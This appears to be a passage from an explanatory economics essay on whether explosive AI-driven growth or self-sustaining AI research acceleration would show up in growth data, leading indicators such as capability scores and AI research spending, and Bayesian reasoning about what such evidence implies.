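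The 13 percent threshold assumes that a shortage of human work never holds back the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. An economy that only just passes the threshold may take many decades to reach explosive growth. In mid-2025, people used generative AI in 5.7 percent of working hours, but this share can't be compared with the threshold because the model counts only tasks that AI does in place of workers.

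A simple hyperbola gives an idea of how output would grow before the explosion. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so an economy growing at 2 percent six years before the explosion would grow as follows.

| Years before the explosion | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 |

After two years, growth has risen from 2 to 3 percent, a change that a break test could need more than a decade to confirm. Two years before the explosion, growth reaches 6 percent, which economists would notice quickly. If the explosion were 60 years away instead of six, the rise from 2 to 3 percent would take 20 years. In the full model, which has several sectors, output could grow steadily for longer and then rise more steeply, because software might improve for some time before its effects reached other industries.

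A single quarter's growth figure would become convincing evidence even later. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, fits a textbook forecasting model to quarterly US GDP growth since late 2020 and calculates the range that should contain 99 percent of future quarters. An annual growth rate of 5 percent falls within that range, but 10 percent is well outside it. On the six-year path, growth reaches 10 percent about 14 months before the explosion.

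The pace of automation also matters. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double long-run growth, so automating the first 8 percent would raise long-run growth less than automating the next 5 percent. If AI automated an additional 1 percent of all tasks each year, long-run growth would double five years before the economy crossed the 13 percent threshold. If AI automated an additional 5 percent each year, the gap would be one year, and actual growth would probably lag behind its long-run rate.

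### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Davidson and colleagues ask what would follow from a given amount of automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how strong the feedback is now. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Basil Halperin is an author of both papers.

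Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. The feedback has three steps:

1. Better algorithms produce more capable models. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given ability takes about 1 percent less computing power to train, adds about 0.065 ECI points.
2. More capable models make researchers more productive, by an unknown percentage per ECI point.
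3. More research effort produces better algorithms. Effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1 percent more effort eventually yields about 1 percent more efficiency.

The loop sustains itself only if the 0.065 ECI points gained in the first step raise research effort by 1 percent in the second. Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

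Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is only about 4 percent per point.

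A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 percent per point, an initial 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. The improvements shrink toward zero unless people keep adding researchers or computing power.

The finding that the loop is too weak depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows the threshold each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

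| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, used in the calculation) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9 percent. But the threshold would be higher if research effort is growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises from 15 percent to about 23 percent.

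The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine of the 16 points, the recent figure would be at the threshold. Their calculation leaves out the economic loop, in which AI earns money that pays for more computing power. Including that loop could push the total past the threshold while the research loop was still too weak to reach it alone.

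Other uncertainties make an acceleration less likely. Some algorithmic improvements help only when developers also train larger models, so a burst of new algorithms would add little without more computing power. Overall, the calculation is moderate evidence that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining by mid-2026, and weak evidence about the following year or two.

### The threshold objection

If AI self-improvement takes off only after a threshold, growth data from before that threshold may show no sign of it. A commenter in an online discussion of the Nordhaus paper made this objection, arguing that the effect of self-accelerating AI is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

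Nordhaus did not answer the objection directly, but his 2017 draft suggests a partial reply. He predicted that if labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, the change "will flash warning signals" and leave people time to think about how to organize society. His model supports this, because capital's share rises for decades before growth explodes. But capital's share need not rise first if research speeds up further research.

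The objection is therefore strong against tests that use output and income shares. It is weaker against measurement in general, because other changes have to happen before an economy reaches the threshold, and those could be measured. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, AI has to automate a growing share of tasks, and in the one by Cunningham and colleagues, each gain in capability has to add more to research than the last one did.

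Economists disagree about how easy that would be. Davidson and colleagues say the labor share, the returns to research and the automated share of tasks can be observed. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research. They consider the effect of capability on research effort the hardest part of the loop to measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists visibility into the automation of research at AI companies as the first priority for policymakers.

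### Measures that move earlier

The leading indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab left out of its tracker respond sooner, but each measures only some of the steps between a new AI ability and higher output.

| Measure | What it can detect early | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | New abilities, soon after a model's release | Whether anyone uses them, and how much they are worth |
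| AI's share of research work | Feedback inside AI companies | The steps that still need people |
| AI spending per researcher | How useful companies expect AI to be | What the spending achieves |
| Business adoption | Spread to other industries | How intensively firms use AI, and with what result |
| Output and productivity | Nothing before AI affects production | Abilities that firms do not yet use |

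Capability scores and growth data have already diverged. Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, yet all three growth indicators in the Stanford tracker were still rated neutral in July 2026. An ECI point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of growth, since it could add a lot of value for programmers and almost none for nurses. The score is more useful for questions about risk. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, says in a research note that it wants to know whether capabilities will accelerate because AI risk depends partly on how capable the systems become.

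AI companies report that AI's role in research has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from staff copying short snippets out of chatbots in 2023–25 to agents that write and edit entire files. The company also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code exaggerate progress, since coding agents have had only a small effect on finished software. A more relevant measure is how well models decide what to do next in AI research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at this in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

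Even an accurate measure of the share of work AI does could overstate how much time it saves. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Suppose the low apples are 60 percent of the crop but take only 20 percent of the picking time. A robot that picks all of them shortens the harvest by only a fifth. To shorten it further, the robot would have to reach higher branches, not just pick faster.

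Spending on AI can respond to a new model within weeks. The programmer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when he guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. No quarterly growth statistic could register a new model that fast. But the chart measures an input, and researchers might spend more simply because a new model costs more to run or because their employer encourages them to use it.

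Adoption surveys give more direct evidence about the rest of the economy. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most managers had seen no gain so far, but more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, too little for a break test to detect in that time. Executives probably base such forecasts on the AI they have seen, so the survey is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

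Early measures also produce false alarms. Suppose the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost nearly halves, so efficiency nearly doubles, but then progress stops until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts like this because AI will probably be better at some parts of research than others. A capability score could therefore rise unusually fast for a year without a lasting acceleration.

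### Positive results with ordinary causes

Bayes' rule applies to positive growth results too. In the first example, the test would have a 20 percent chance of finding an acceleration if a transformation was coming within ten years, and a 5 percent chance if it wasn't. Finding one would raise the belief that a transformation was coming from 20 to 50 percent. But if ordinary causes produced the same result 20 percent of the time, the belief would not change.

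The next table gives rough guesses for three results that economists might see over the next few years. The last column again starts from a belief of 20 percent.

| Result | Probability if a transformation is coming | Probability if not | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income keeps rising | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Productivity growth stays one point higher for three years | 0.5 | 0.2 | 38% |
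| Output grows 10 percent in a year, with no slump beforehand | 0.1 | 0.001 | 96% |

Capital's share of income has been rising since about 2000, and growing market power could keep it rising without automation. A continued rise is therefore likely with or without transformative AI, so it would be only weak evidence of transformative AI.

Faster productivity growth is somewhat better evidence, but a boom or an ordinary technology could cause it. The computer-driven revival that began in the mid-1990s lasted nearly a decade, and during that time the data would have supported an economist who thought an explosion had started. Output growth can mislead in the same way. FAI notes that US GDP grew faster than 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024. One was 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and the other was 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

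Ordinary technologies have never produced a year of 10 percent growth in the modern United States, so such a year would be close to conclusive evidence of transformative AI, unless the economy was recovering from a slump. But most paths to a transformation would not produce such a year soon, so its absence is only weak evidence against transformative AI.

### Capability without growth

AI capable of transforming the economy could also exist for years before it affected output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from work that it actually does. Companies may keep employing people for work that AI could do because they are slow to reorganize or because regulations require it. Local opposition to data centers can also delay the computing power that AI needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that developers canceled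 at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI might also accelerate in some abilities and not others, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI would become much better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer quickly. It would improve much less at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Economic growth would then stay ordinary while AI research sped up, so the growth tests would correctly find no acceleration in output but miss the one in AI. The narrow progress could spread later, for example if it led to systems that learn new jobs from very little data. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

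People could even respond to better AI by working less. FAI cites a 2021 study by Mark Aguiar and colleagues suggesting that better video games led young men to work less. If AI mostly improved entertainment, people might be much better off while output grew no faster.

With delays like these, a growth test that detects no acceleration is much weaker evidence about what AI can do than about what the economy is doing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI able to transform the economy will exist within two years, and expects output to respond several years later. The probability of detecting no acceleration might then be 0.9 if such AI will exist within two years and 0.95 if it won't. That result would lower their estimate only to 19 percent, compared with 5 percent when the claim was about the transformation itself.

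Economists can therefore accept data that show no acceleration and still be worried. On July 13, 2026, twelve days after the Stanford tracker's ratings, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in signing a statement warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Tom Cunningham, lead author on the paper that found the research loop still too weak, was one of the organizers.
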